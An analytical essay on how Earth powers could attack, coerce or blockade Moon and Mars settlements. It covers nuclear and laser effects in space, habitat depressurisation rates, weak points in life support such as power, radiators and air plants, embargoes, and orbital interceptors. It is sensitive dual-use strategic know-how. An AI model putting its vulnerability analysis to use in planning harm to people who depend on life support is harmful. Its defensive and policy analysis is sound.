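To match the energy of a 100-kiloton warhead, an attacker would have to launch about 130,000 tonnes of projectiles at the Moon along the lowest-energy path. A power that already has nuclear warheads could therefore deliver that energy much more easily by using one, although the explosion would not have all the effects it would have on Earth.

Near Earth's surface, most of a nuclear weapon's energy turns into a fireball and a blast wave because the air absorbs its X-rays within a few metres. Snyder, Putney and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non-Military Satellites*, explain that in space there is no blast wave, and the X-rays, which carry 70 to 80 per cent of the energy, travel on until they hit something. Their formula for the X-ray energy reaching each square metre is

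F = 2.3 × 10¹¹ × Y / r²

where F is in joules per square metre, Y is the yield in kilotons and r is the distance in metres. They put the risk of heat damage to satellites, whose solar panels are especially vulnerable, at about 400 joules per square metre. By the formula, one megaton would deliver that much at about 760 kilometres. On the Moon, hills and the curve of the ground would shelter a good deal of equipment within that distance.

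Neutrons and gamma rays also travel freely. The RAND team found that neutrons from one megaton could upset satellite electronics up to about 40 kilometres away. People are more vulnerable than electronics. The House Select Committee on Astronautics and Space Exploration's *Space Handbook* (1959) compared a 20-kiloton explosion at sea level with one in space, and found that doses able to kill or quickly incapacitate a person reached 8 to 17 times as far in space. It suggested that multi-megaton weapons might have lethal radii of hundreds of miles, which would make a crewed warship more vulnerable than an uncrewed one.

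Snyder and colleagues say that no practical shielding against neutrons and gamma rays exists for satellites. The obstacle is weight, but a settlement on the ground could use the soil around it. Three metres of soil would reduce the gamma rays by a factor of thousands. Settlers would probably want a thick cover anyway, because cosmic rays are a constant danger.

The main threat to a buried town is shock through the ground. X-rays can heat a surface so quickly that a shock wave runs into the material beneath and cracks it. Engineers who study asteroid deflection hope to use a related effect. *The Deflector Selector* (2018) adds up the push that X-rays, neutrons, gamma rays and bomb debris would each give an asteroid when a weapon explodes some distance from it. A near miss could therefore violently jolt a settlement inside a small asteroid.

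An explosion in contact with the ground puts far more energy into it. In a 1962 American test in Nevada, a 104-kiloton device buried about 190 metres down dug a crater 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep. An attacker couldn't bury a warhead that deep on the Moon, and its crater would be smaller, but 20 metres of soil would not save anyone close by. Against nuclear weapons, the settlers would do better to space their habitats several kilometres apart and intercept incoming warheads. Every warhead that gets through could destroy a habitat, so interception has to work almost perfectly.

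Mars is different because its surface air is about as dense as Earth's air 30 kilometres up. According to Snyder and colleagues, air at that height still absorbs a nuclear explosion's X-rays close to the burst, forming a fireball and a weaker shock wave. A town on Mars would therefore also face some blast, though much less than a city on Earth.

A power on Earth that exploded nuclear weapons nearby would risk damaging its own satellites. In 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton explosion at a height of 400 kilometres, in a test called Starfish Prime. Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion. The electrons lasted about a year and a half on average and damaged several satellites. This risk would not deter an attack on a settlement on the Moon or Mars. Neither has a global magnetic field to trap electrons, and a one-megaton explosion at the Moon would expose satellites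 around Earth to less than a hundredth of the X-rays needed to put them at risk.

### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

International law might limit such attacks. In Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states promise not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around Earth, install them on celestial bodies, or station them elsewhere in space. They also promise to use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes. Article IV also bans military bases, fortifications, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there.

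The Outer Space Treaty has large gaps. It doesn't define weapons of mass destruction, and it leaves states free to send ballistic missiles through space, even with nuclear warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* points out. A lawyer for the terrestrial power could argue that a warhead fired from Earth straight at the Moon is passing through space and isn't stationed there. That would be harder to argue for a warhead that spends months on its way to Mars, though no court has ruled on either case. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) notes that Article IV of the treaty doesn't necessarily exclude other kinds of weapons from Earth orbit, so a power could keep tungsten rods there without obviously breaking it.

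A state can also leave the treaty on a year's notice, or break it. Russia may intend to station a nuclear warhead above Earth, according to Scientific American's *What Happens if a Nuke Goes Off in Space?* The same article of the treaty also restricts the defenders. Settlers may heap soil on their homes to block radiation, but a state may not build a fortification on the Moon, even from the same soil.

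### Lasers and distance

A laser beam arrives at the speed of light, so nobody can see it coming or dodge it. Its weakness is that it spreads. Even a perfect mirror can't focus light to a spot smaller than

spot radius = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / mirror width

The RAND team expected a space laser to need a mirror about 10 metres wide for use against missiles. With a mirror 10 metres wide and infrared light with a wavelength of 1 micrometre, the laser's spot would have a radius of about 47 metres at the Moon and about 6.7 kilometres at Mars when the planet is closest to Earth.

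A one-megawatt beam spread over the lunar spot delivers about 145 watts per square metre, a tenth as much as sunlight. On Mars it would be too faint to warm anything. At 1,000 kilometres the same laser would be formidable, because its spot would be only 12 centimetres in radius. According to Preston and colleagues, burning through a missile's propellant tank takes 1 to 30 kilojoules per square centimetre, which the beam would deliver in half a second to 15 seconds.

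An attacker who wants to burn things on the Moon with a laser of this size therefore has to take it there. The laser would then be within reach of the settlers' own weapons, and a satellite in low lunar orbit would spend most of its time below the town's horizon. The usual design burns 2 or 3 kilograms of chemical fuel per second at one megawatt, and all of that fuel would have to come from Earth. Preston and colleagues modelled 24 such lasers defending against a salvo of missiles on Earth. The lasers destroyed between one and six missiles, depending on when the salvo started, and the other side could work out the best moment from the satellites' published orbits. Settlers trying to launch a ship past a ring of lasers could time their launch in the same way.

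Soil is also an excellent defence against lasers. A beam delivering 30 kilojoules per square centimetre would boil away only about 2 centimetres of it. The beam would still threaten equipment that has to stay outside, such as solar panels, radiators and especially cameras, which a laser can blind at much lower power. Settlers on the far side of the Moon would be safe from any laser on Earth, because Earth never rises there.

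All this assumes a 10-metre mirror, but physics allows a bigger one. DE-STAR is a proposed solar-powered square array of many small lasers that would work together as one large mirror, intended to push asteroids off course and propel spacecraft. In *Minimum Safe Distances for DE-STAR Space Lasers*, Hibberd (2024) calculated how far from Earth each version would have to be to keep its beam below 100 watts per square metre when it reached the planet. An astronomical unit (au) is the distance from Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres.

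| Version | Side of the square | Power near Earth | Minimum safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE-STAR 0 | 1 m | 700 W | about 35,000 km in infrared, beyond the Moon in ultraviolet |
| DE-STAR 1 | 10 m | 70 kW | beyond the Moon at most wavelengths |
| DE-STAR 2 | 100 m | 7 MW | 0.1 to 0.7 au |
| DE-STAR 3 | 1 km | 700 MW | at least 3 au, or 5 in ultraviolet |
| DE-STAR 4 | 10 km | 70 GW | 30 to 40 au, perhaps over 70 in ultraviolet |

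The distances for the two largest versions allow for the arrays producing less power far from the Sun, where sunlight is weaker. They are not weapon ranges, because 100 watts per square metre is less than a tenth of sunlight and would hurt nobody. However, a DE-STAR 3 near Earth, at a wavelength of 1 micrometre, would put about 75 kilowatts on each square metre of a spot some 110 metres wide on Mars at its closest. That is 55 times as strong as sunlight at Earth and could wreck solar panels and radiators, although it would barely heat a buried town. The array would be a kilometre wide, while the International Space Station, the largest structure anyone has built in orbit, is about 109 metres across. Article IV does not ban all weapons in orbit, although Hibberd reads it that way, and a laser built to deflect asteroids would probably be legal even under that reading.

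### Landing and taking the place

Soldiers are the slowest and most delicate thing an attacker could send. If a power wanted to land 100 of them on the Moon, it might need a tonne per soldier, including the suit, weapons, air and food, and a ship that weighs another 100 tonnes empty. At the mass ratio of 5.2 for a soft landing, the ship must leave low Earth orbit with about 840 tonnes of propellant. Delivering that would take eight or nine tanker flights at 100 tonnes each, and it doesn't include propellant for the return trip. If the same departure mass were sent to hit the Moon without braking, about 430 tonnes of metal and unused propellant would strike the surface with the energy of about 330 tonnes of TNT.

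The ship also has to slow down in full view of the settlers, at the end of a path they can predict. It is easier to stop than a projectile, because a hole in its tank makes it crash, while a projectile with a hole in it still hits. Settlers could block their landing pads with boulders, forcing the ship to land on rough ground some distance away. The soldiers would then have to cross open country in pressure suits to reach a few airlocks whose positions both sides know.

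Once inside, the soldiers have to fight without letting out the air, while the settlers control the doors, lights and power. Soldiers in suits might survive a loss of pressure better than the residents, but they would then capture a wrecked settlement full of dead people. Even if they took the settlement intact, a single hostile engineer could do a lot of damage in a night.

A power that wants a working settlement would therefore do much better to arrive with permission. It could send police as passengers, bribe the managers, or back one faction of residents against another. It could also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which, as Haqq-Misra explains, lets states visit each other's installations if they give reasonable notice and accept visits in return. The state that registers a spacecraft or habitat also keeps jurisdiction over it and its personnel, wherever they are. If the terrestrial power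 had registered the settlement's modules, it would have a case under current law for calling the landing law enforcement.

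## How a pressurised habitat fails

Projectiles would kill most settlers by letting out their air, and many people think one hole would be enough. According to Nautilus, Cockell claims that a large enough hole in a dome would kill thousands. Whether he is right depends on how large the hole must be, which a short calculation can show.

### How quickly the air escapes

Air rushing into a vacuum passes through the narrowest part of a hole at the speed of sound and no faster. It has thinned by then, so each square metre of hole lets out about 198 cubic metres of room-temperature cabin air per second. As the pressure inside drops, less air leaves each second, and the pressure falls along an exponential curve:

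time to fall to 37% = volume / (198 × hole area)

The volume is in cubic metres, the area in square metres and the time in seconds. The 37 per cent is 1/e, with the same e as in the rocket equation.

| Habitat | Hole | Time to fall to 72% | Time to fall to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module of 1,000 m³ | 10 cm² | 27 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Dome of 1 million m³ | 1 m² | 27 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Rotating habitat of 1 billion m³ | 1 m² | 19 days | 58 days |

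The module and the dome take the same time because the dome is a thousand times larger and so is its hole.

At 37 per cent of sea-level pressure, the air is as thin as on a mountain 7,600 metres high, and most people would pass out within minutes. The more useful deadline is when pressure falls to 72 per cent, or 550 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), the air pressure at about 3,000 metres. *Collision in Space*, an analysis of a space station accident, treats this as the point where changes in body and mind become a concern. An oxygen mask gives people much longer, because someone breathing pure oxygen can think clearly down to about 19 per cent, which the module and the dome would reach after two hours and twenty minutes.

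These times are too short because a jet of air narrows as it leaves a sharp-edged hole. Turyshev (2026) allows for this in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, which raises the 84 minutes to two hours. The leak would not sweep people out unless they were standing beside it. Ten metres from a one-square-metre hole, the air moves at about 0.3 metres per second, a light draught. Someone could walk up with a patch, and the air would press it against the wall with ten tonnes of force per square metre. *Space station integrated wall design and penetration damage control* describes tools and procedures developed and tested for repairing a space station's pierced wall from inside.

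A large projectile would let the air out much faster. The rocket stage that hit the Moon in August 2026 was 3.7 metres wide. If it went end-on through the roof of the million-cubic-metre dome and left a hole of its own width, the pressure would fall to 37 per cent of its initial value in eight minutes. The stage would then hit the floor with the energy of almost three tonnes of TNT. Cockell's claim therefore holds for a dome hit by a large projectile, but a small hole would leave time to respond.

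### Very large habitats, and walls that tear

NASA's 1975 summer study of space settlements designed a ring-shaped habitat for 10,000 people, now known as the Stanford torus. It is 1.8 kilometres across and holds roughly 69 million cubic metres of air. An appendix, *Meteoroids and Space Habitats*, which the National Space Society republishes, estimates the damage from meteoroids arriving at 40 kilometres per second. A one-gram meteoroid would break a window panel, and the habitat would lose 1 per cent of its air per hour. By the formula above, that rate corresponds to a hole of about one square metre. A 100-gram meteoroid would reduce the pressure to 40 per cent in ten hours, and a one-tonne meteoroid would do major structural damage.

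According to the appendix, meteoroids pose little danger to habitats a kilometre across. That is reasonable for chance impacts, but an attacker can aim and keep firing. A projectile of about seven kilograms at 5 kilometres per second carries as much energy as the 100-gram meteoroid. The appendix also treats a meteoroid that gets through the hull as an explosion at the point of entry, so the blast could kill some people long before the air ran short.

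The formula assumes that the hole stays the same size, but a wall under tension can tear. The longest crack it can have without tearing varies with the inverse square of the stress, so doubling a wall's thickness lets it tolerate a crack four times as long. For thick aerospace aluminium stressed to 150 megapascals, the limit is about 2.5 centimetres. Tension also grows with the habitat's size. At sea-level pressure, a cylinder with a radius of 100 metres has about 1,000 tonnes of force pulling on every metre of its length. Large habitats, which leak most slowly, are therefore most at risk of tearing unless their builders add ribs or bands to stop a crack from spreading.

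A 1976 MIT study, *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, reduced that load by using air at two-fifths of sea-level pressure, half of it oxygen. People would get as much oxygen as at sea level, but fires would burn more fiercely. The designers considered a projectile that struck where four hull plates met and knocked out all four, leaving a hole of four square metres. They found that residents would begin to run short of oxygen after 40 minutes, and thought this was enough time to move them into pressure-tight shelters and send in a repair team. The designers also compared aluminium and steel by a standard called leak before break. A wall meets this standard if a growing crack goes right through and leaks while it is still too short to make the wall tear open. This helps with fatigue and small flaws, but a projectile can make a hole that is already long enough for the wall to tear.

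Finding the leak may take longer than patching it. The MIT designers divided the hull into compartments with pressure sensors, which could detect a leak after one compartment had lost 60 kilograms of air, or 0.0016 per cent of the colony's supply. *Real-time rapid leakage estimation for deep space habitats using exponentially-weighted adaptively-refined search* (2022) estimates the size of the hole from the falling pressure. The crew can use this estimate to work out how long they have, but not where the hole is.

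### Mir and the International Space Station

On 25 June 1997, a seven-tonne cargo ship hit the Spektr module of the Russian space station Mir at about 3 metres per second during a test of manual docking. The station, with three people on board, began losing air through a hole. According to *Collision in Space*, the crew had about 28 minutes before the pressure reached 550 mm Hg. Mir held 380 cubic metres of air, so by the formula the hole measured about 4 square centimetres, smaller than a postage stamp.

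The crew knew which module to seal because one of them had seen the impact through a window. But they had to disconnect or cut the cables running through the hatchway before they could close the hatch. According to NASA's *Collision and Recovery*, they spent about a minute trying to untie a heavy hatch cover, then gave up and used a thinner one, which the escaping air pushed into place. They sealed Spektr about 11 minutes after the collision. A status report from NASA (1997), written that day, gives the lowest pressure in the rest of the station as 675 mm Hg, against a normal 750. Shuttle astronauts later looked for the hole by watching for escaping ice particles while the crew pumped air back into Spektr, but nobody could pinpoint it.

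The crew had saved the station's air, but the station lost power. Newcott (2021) reports in *Remembering near-death dramas on a Russian space station* that the damaged solar array had supplied about half of Mir's electricity. Some of the disconnected cables had carried Spektr's share to the other modules. The station tumbled, its main computer shut down, and the outage lasted about a day and a half. Three weeks later, a tired crewman unplugged the wrong cable and blacked out the station again. The crew then discovered that they couldn't switch on their escape capsule unless the station had power.

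The leak in the International Space Station is much smaller and has lasted much longer. Since September 2019 air has escaped through cracks in a short tunnel between the Russian Zvezda module and a docking port. Space Daily's *A Russian module called Zvezda has been venting the space station's air* (2026) reports that the station was at one point losing 1.7 kilograms a day, and that NASA's auditors consider the leak the station's highest open safety risk. A single hole about a third of a millimetre across would leak at that rate. If nobody replaced the air, the station's pressure would fall to 37 per cent of normal in about two years.

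The auditors are probably more concerned about tearing. In Scientific American's *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks* (2026), the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell says a small crack could get "catastrophically bigger" and destroy the station, though he considers this unlikely. In March 2026 a NASA official told Congress that the leaks had stopped, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter Due to Russian Segment* (2026). In the first week of June, leakage rose to two pounds (0.9 kilograms) of air a day. On 5 June five of the seven crew members sheltered in a docked capsule while two cosmonauts prepared to cut a bracket near the suspected cracks. The Russian space agency then called off the work, NASA said.

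Zak reports in *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda* that the station's partners have since decided to keep the tunnel permanently closed. Wicho (2026) reports in *La cápsula de carga Progress MS-36 se convierte en la primera* that on 26 November a Russian cargo ship docked at the Rassvet module instead, the first of its type to do so. The ship will move to the port behind the leaking tunnel in March 2027 at the earliest, so that its engines can raise the station's orbit. On both stations, closing a hatch contained a leak that the crew could not repair.

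### The other things that keep people alive

An attacker who can't open a habitat may be able to stop the machines inside it. Turyshev sets out the condition for surviving such a failure: people must detect the fault, isolate it and restore the service before the stock they are living on runs out. The time available is

endurance = (stock − minimum needed) / net rate of use

Each stored supply protects only against a shortage of that supply, so a full water tank does not help if the air is escaping. The times below are rough estimates based on physiology and simple arithmetic.

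| What stops | What happens | How long people have |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Air, cooling and water systems stop once batteries run down | Hours to about a week |
| Heat removal | The habitat overheats unless people switch machines off | Hours to days |
| Oxygen and carbon dioxide plant | Carbon dioxide builds up | 11 hours in a crowded shelter, about 9 days with 100 m³ each |
| Water plant | Tanks run dry | Size of the tanks, plus about 3 days |
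| Food production | Stores run out | Size of the stores, plus several weeks |
| Docking ports, landing pads and launch sites | Nobody can arrive or leave | Months or years, depending on stocks |

Carbon dioxide becomes dangerous before oxygen runs out. Each person breathes out about a kilogram of it a day. Without scrubbers, and with 100 cubic metres of air per person, it reaches 5 per cent in about nine days. That is enough to make people breathless and unwell, while the oxygen is still at nearly 16 per cent. In a pressure shelter with 5 cubic metres per person, it reaches the same level in 11 hours, so a shelter that size without its own scrubbers protects people for less than a day.

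The cooling system may be the most exposed part of a habitat. Turyshev calculates that a settlement of 1,000 people would use an average of 11.8 megawatts of electricity, or 19.5 if it made its own replacement equipment. Nearly all of that ends up as heat. A radiator at room temperature sheds about 400 watts per square metre, so shedding 11.8 megawatts would take about 29,000 square metres of radiator, the area of four football pitches. Hotter radiators can be much smaller, but all of them have to stay above ground, where small holes in the pipes could force the settlement to shut down its industry.

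Residents could probably survive that by switching off everything except life support. Losing power is worse because it stops so many other systems. A solar-powered town near the Moon's equator also has to run on stored energy through two-week nights, so an attacker would presumably strike at dusk.

Occasional attacks that disable a wastewater plant without destroying it could make a town fail, even if the town would have survived any one of them. Turyshev considers a plant that is out of action for ten days in every 35. It has to handle 35 days of waste in 25 days, so it needs at least 1.4 times its normal capacity. With less, the backlog grows with each outage, and a bigger tank only delays the overflow.

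Losing a port or launch site kills nobody at first. In November 2025 a service platform collapsed at the launch pad in Baikonur, Kazakhstan, that Russia used for its flights to the International Space Station. According to Zak's *Progress MS-33 to re-supply the ISS*, the next Russian cargo ship left in March 2026, three months late and more than six months after the previous one. The crew could rely on supplies on board and ships from other countries. A settlement with one landing pad and one supplier would be much worse off.

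### Who controls the air

Cockell argues that this dependence on machinery makes people easy to rule. In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008), he writes that lethal surroundings will force settlers to accept far more regulation than people on Earth do, and that their dependence on one another will give somebody the means to control them. He expects the usual buffers against tyranny to be weak or missing. In *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* (2010), he traces part of the danger to the way people must build early settlements.

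A power on Earth, like a tyrant inside the settlement, could govern the town without an army if it bribed or replaced the few people who run the air plant. Rebels on Mars could not flee to the hills, as they might on Earth, without taking their air with them. Fighting for the plant might wreck it, and a strike by its engineers would endanger their own families. One man blacked out Mir by accident when he disconnected the wrong cable, so sabotage would be easy, but everyone would suffer, including the saboteur.

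The usual reply to Cockell's worry is that central control comes from the habitat's design, which settlers can change. They could build several plants under separate management and give each district doors it can close and enough stored air and power for weeks. Then nobody could threaten the whole town from one control room. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the worry. A hundred people with one plant and one manager may be less free than ten thousand people with ten plants, because the hundred have nowhere else to go. Small habitats would protect liberty only if residents could move between them without permission.

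Duplicate plants also provide less safety than they appear to. If each of two plants has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent, provided the failures are independent. But an enemy will try to hit both, and one fault may stop both if they share software, a power line or a cooling loop.

### A dome, a buried town and a scattered one

Suppose 2,000 people share a million cubic metres of air, which could fill a surface dome, a town of ten sealed sections under 20 metres of soil, or 20 habitats at the same depth, several kilometres apart and each with its own plant.

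| | Surface dome | Buried town | Dispersed habitats |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sharing one body of air | 2,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Time for a 1 m² hole to bring the pressure to 72% | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes | About 80 seconds |
| Solid four-tonne projectile | Probably kills many | Cover may stop it | Cover may stop it |
| Nuclear explosion at the surface | Probably kills everyone | Could kill everyone | Probably kills one habitat's residents |
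| Main weakness | The roof | Shared plant and radiators | Cost and shared services |

Dividing the air among smaller spaces puts fewer people at risk from one hole but gives them less time to react. The 100 residents of a small habitat would need masks within reach and a shelter a few steps away, while people in the dome would not have to react immediately. The dome loses this advantage if the hole is several square metres in area.

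Burying the habitat does the most to prevent a hole. Turyshev estimates that protection from cosmic rays on Mars would already take about 63,000 tonnes of cover per hectare, or roughly 4 metres of soil. Twenty metres would take nearly five times as much. The soil's weight also counters the air pressure inside, which reduces the tension in the walls. About 18 metres of soil on Mars, or 37 on the Moon, would balance normal air pressure. But if the air escapes, the roof has to hold up the soil by itself, or the residents will be crushed. Lava tubes would save the digging, but their rock may be cracked, so the settlers would still need to build airtight habitats inside.

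Dispersal is the best of these measures against nuclear weapons, but it is expensive. Twenty habitats need about 2.7 times as much wall as one habitat of the same shape and total volume, as well as 20 sets of machinery and a way to travel between them. However, a settlement with more habitats needs less spare living space. If it has two and must evacuate one, the other has to hold everybody, whereas with 20, each of the other 19 takes in five or six people.

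A new settlement could probably afford only one or two habitats at first, so it would be most vulnerable in its early years. A mature settlement could have enough habitats to make it very hard for an attacker to kill everyone by puncturing them. But those habitats might still share a landing pad and a few specialist repair crews, and depend on the same imported parts, and a patient attacker would target those.

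## Cutting off supplies

A patient attacker may be able to coerce a settlement without damaging it, by embargoing supplies from Earth. A government that controls the rockets can do this by withholding launch licences. It can call the delay a safety review and end it as soon as the settlers give in. Settlers may doubt that anyone would bomb them over a tax, but they would easily believe a threat to delay their supplies.

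An embargo fails if somebody else is willing to sell. The power must then blockade the settlement to stop other countries' ships, which means threatening third parties who may be able to shoot back. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways into West Berlin. The Western allies flew in food and coal, and the Soviets could have stopped the aircraft only by firing on them. The Soviet Union reopened the routes after almost eleven months.

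### How long the stocks last

If settlers can use their whole stock, the endurance formula for a failed plant also works for an embargo:

days = stock / (daily use × (1 − closure))

where closure is the share that they recycle or make themselves. Turyshev gives typical daily needs of 4 kilograms of water, 0.84 of oxygen and 0.62 of dry food per person. At a round 5 kilograms each, 1,000 people use 5 tonnes a day.

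| Closure | Net loss per day | Stock for 780 days between Mars windows | How long 100 tonnes lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 kg | 3,900 t | 20 days |
| 90% | 500 kg | 390 t | 200 days |
| 98% | 100 kg | 78 t | 2.7 years |
| 99.9% | 5 kg | 3.9 t | 55 years |

The last few percentage points make the most difference. Going from 90 to 98 per cent multiplies endurance by five, and one Starship could then carry enough for the whole interval. Prudent settlers on Mars would also allow for a missed delivery, which would double the stock to 156 tonnes, still far less than the 30,000 tonnes of equipment that Turyshev allows for a settlement of this size.

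Settlers on the Moon may be less prepared for an embargo than settlers on Mars, who have to keep 26 months of supplies just to live there. If ships can reach the Moon every ten days, nobody has much commercial reason to pay for two years of storage, and an embargo on a town with a month's stock would hurt within weeks.

Engineers have come closer to fully recycling water than any other supply. NASA announced in 2023 that the International Space Station was recovering 98 per cent of its water, up from 93 or 94, after adding a device that extracts the remaining water from urine brine. For 1,000 people, that improvement would cut water losses from about 260 kilograms a day to 80. But in August 2023 a leak alarm shut the device down. The crew found no leak, only a corroded sensor, according to *Brine Processor Assembly 2023-24*. A similar failure in a settlement would make its water run out about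 three times as fast.

The 98 per cent also applies only to water that the station collects. Turyshev calculates that if a plant were out of action 1 per cent of the time and the settlers threw away the untreated water, their losses would rise from 29 tonnes a year to 43.5. Settlers with access to ice could dig up that much for as long as their digging machines worked.

Settlements are much further from growing all their own food than from recycling all their water and oxygen. Suppose the 1,000 settlers recycle 98 per cent of their water and oxygen but import everything they eat. Recycling then meets 87 per cent of their total needs by mass, yet between launch windows they still need 484 tonnes of imported dry food, against 75 tonnes of water and oxygen. Growing the food would make them safer, but it may not be worthwhile in peacetime. *An Independent Assessment of the Technical Feasibility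 of the Mars One Mission* (Do, Ho and colleagues, 2014) found that a farm on Mars, with its lights and spare parts, would require more cargo from Earth than sending food, even after 20 years. It also found that the crops would produce so much oxygen that the habitat would become a fire risk.

### Spare parts, electronics and medicines

Mars One, a now-defunct Dutch venture, planned to land four people on Mars every 26 months with no way home. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Do and colleagues listed 117 kinds of equipment that the settlers would need for life support and for making water, oxygen and nitrogen. Using failure rates from space station hardware where they could, they worked out how many spares would give the crew a 99 per cent chance of having enough until the next delivery.

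Each crew of four needed 13.5 tonnes of spare parts, or about 3.4 tonnes per person. At 90 per cent closure, one person's air, water and food for the same period weigh 390 kilograms. The need for spare parts grew with the colony, because each new crew brought another set of machines. After 130 months, spare parts made up 62 per cent of the mass brought from Earth.

A settlement with more reliable machines would still need many spares. Do and colleagues found that doubling the average time between failures cut the mass of spares by only about 15 per cent. Some parts need replacing on a fixed schedule, however rarely they fail, and a crew that can't predict which part will fail needs a spare of almost every kind of part.

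In an example from Turyshev, a settlement has 20 machines of one type, each of which fails on average once in 30 years. In five years without deliveries, the settlers should expect 3.3 failures, but they need eight spares to be 99 per cent sure of having enough. If the machines were twice as reliable, they would still need five. If a local workshop could replace a failed machine in about five weeks, one spare would be enough.

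A larger town also needs fewer spares in proportion to its expected failures. A town with 2,000 of these machines should expect 333 failures in five years and would need about 376 spares, a margin of 13 per cent instead of 140. The MIT figure is therefore probably too high for a large town, and the team acknowledged that crews could save weight by sharing common parts. The figure is also uncertain. *Comments on the MIT Assessment of the Mars One Plan*, a NASA paper, says that the space station's life support was developed for weightlessness and wouldn't suit Martian gravity, but it agrees that spares are a large and growing burden. In a journal version of their study, Do, Owens and colleagues (2015) judged the Mars One plan infeasible and suggested printing parts from Martian materials.

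Turyshev estimates that a settlement of 1,000 people would have to replace 1,510 tonnes of equipment a year, or 3.2 tonnes per person between launch windows. This is close to the MIT figure partly by luck, because Turyshev counts all the settlement's equipment but assumes that it lasts longer. If replacement stopped, half the equipment would be gone in about 14 years, and the electronics probably sooner.

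A town could eventually make most of this itself. But Turyshev warns that a factory can make 99 per cent of its output by mass from local materials and still depend completely on imported electronics, seals, catalysts and drugs. For 1,000 people, the remaining 1 per cent would be about 15 tonnes a year. Settlers could stockpile that much, but they would need enough of each essential item, since spare seals of one type can't replace those of another.

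Medicines are hard to stockpile because they expire. Of 91 medicines on the space station with recorded shelf lives in 2023, 54 expired within three years, while a missed delivery to Mars means waiting 52 months. Many drugs still work after their expiry date, but doctors would have to find out which. Turyshev also describes a portable blood analyser on the station that needed regular software updates, an access code and refrigerated cartridges with a shelf life of six months. A supplier on Earth could disable such a machine by withholding the code.

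### The smallest population that could manage alone

Estimates of how many people a self-sufficient society would need range from about a hundred to more than a hundred million.

A much-quoted calculation from 2020 puts the minimum population for a Mars settlement at 110. It compares the hours of work that survival requires with the hours the settlers have. The work per person shrinks as the group grows, because people can share the results of each job. In a group of 100, each person's share of the work of running an oxygen plant falls to a twenty-fifth of what it would be for someone living alone, while the share of building homes falls only to about a quarter. At 110 people, the work fits into the time available.

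The minimum of 110 settlers rests on severe assumptions. The settlers start with a finished base and live under one dome in air that is 80 per cent oxygen, but they have no computers or robots and must make their own iron, glass, solar cells and spacesuits. The hours for each task are rough personal estimates. The calculation also sets aside 10 hours a day for sleeping, eating and washing, then mistakenly uses those 10 hours, instead of the other 14, as the time available for work. Correcting this would lower the minimum. A more serious objection is that 110 people may be unable to make a solar cell without computers, however many hours they have.

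*An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023) simulated even smaller groups, starting with as few as four people, to find out which personalities cope best with accidents and late deliveries. The simulated settlers had a finished base, a nuclear generator and food shipments from Earth every 78 weeks, so the study did not test life under an embargo.

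A settlement also needs enough people to limit inbreeding. Turyshev calculates that keeping inbreeding below 5 per cent over 40 generations takes about 390 people having children under ideal conditions, and keeping it below 1 per cent takes about 1,990. The whole population would have to be larger, though frozen eggs and sperm from Earth could reduce the number. *Mars Colonization* cites a figure of at least 5,000 people for long-term survival. Inbreeding hardly matters in a siege, however, because 40 generations is about a thousand years.

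The highest estimates come from economic arguments. The New York Times' *Elon Musk, Mars and the Modern Economy* reports that the science fiction writer Charles Stross thought a Martian colony would have to start with a hundred million people, and the columnist considered even that too low. Modern products depend on so many specialised trades that a small society can't staff them all. Between these extremes, Smithsonian magazine's *A Million People on Mars May Not Be Wishful Thinking* describes a modelling study in which a self-sufficient population reaches one million within a century. The study forecasts growth and does not show that self-sufficiency requires a million people.

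Much of the disagreement is about what the settlers would be willing to do without. The 110 would have roughly the technology of a village, plus the ability to make solar cells, while Stross's hundred million would keep a modern economy. A town under embargo needs something in between. It must keep making pumps, sensors and simple controllers, but it could manage with crude chips and few luxuries. How many people this takes depends heavily on how much work robots can do, although early robotic industry in space would also need precision parts from Earth, according to *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026).

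Skran (2024), in *Critique of “A City on Mars” and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, argues for settling space as fast as possible, but expects the first free-flying settlements to depend on trade and a self-sustaining civilisation to follow hundreds of years later. For most of that time, an embargo would be a serious threat.

### Stopping rockets as they climb

If a rival country supplies the settlers, the power could bomb that country's launch pads, but that would be an open attack on its territory. Weapons in orbit could instead hit the rockets as they climb. The United States may build such weapons for missile defence. Golden Dome, a system that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that destroy missiles in the first few minutes of flight, while their engines are burning. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns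 that a state able to intercept launches could also keep its rivals out of space.

CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, estimated in May 2026 that such a system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Its estimate assumes 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough to engage ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The Pentagon's figure for Golden Dome is $185 billion, but CBO had too little information about the Pentagon's design to compare the two directly. Defense One (2026) reported that CBO's total falls to $448 billion without the interceptors. The interceptors therefore cost around $740 billion, or $74 billion for each missile they could engage at once.

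The numbers are so large because, as with tungsten rods, most of the fleet is out of position at any moment, and the boost phase lasts only three to five minutes. By a rough calculation, an interceptor that has two minutes to fly at 6 kilometres per second can reach targets up to 720 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers about one three-hundredth of Earth's surface, so keeping one interceptor within reach of every possible launch site takes about 300 in orbit. CBO's design has 780 for each missile, which allows for a second shot or a later start.

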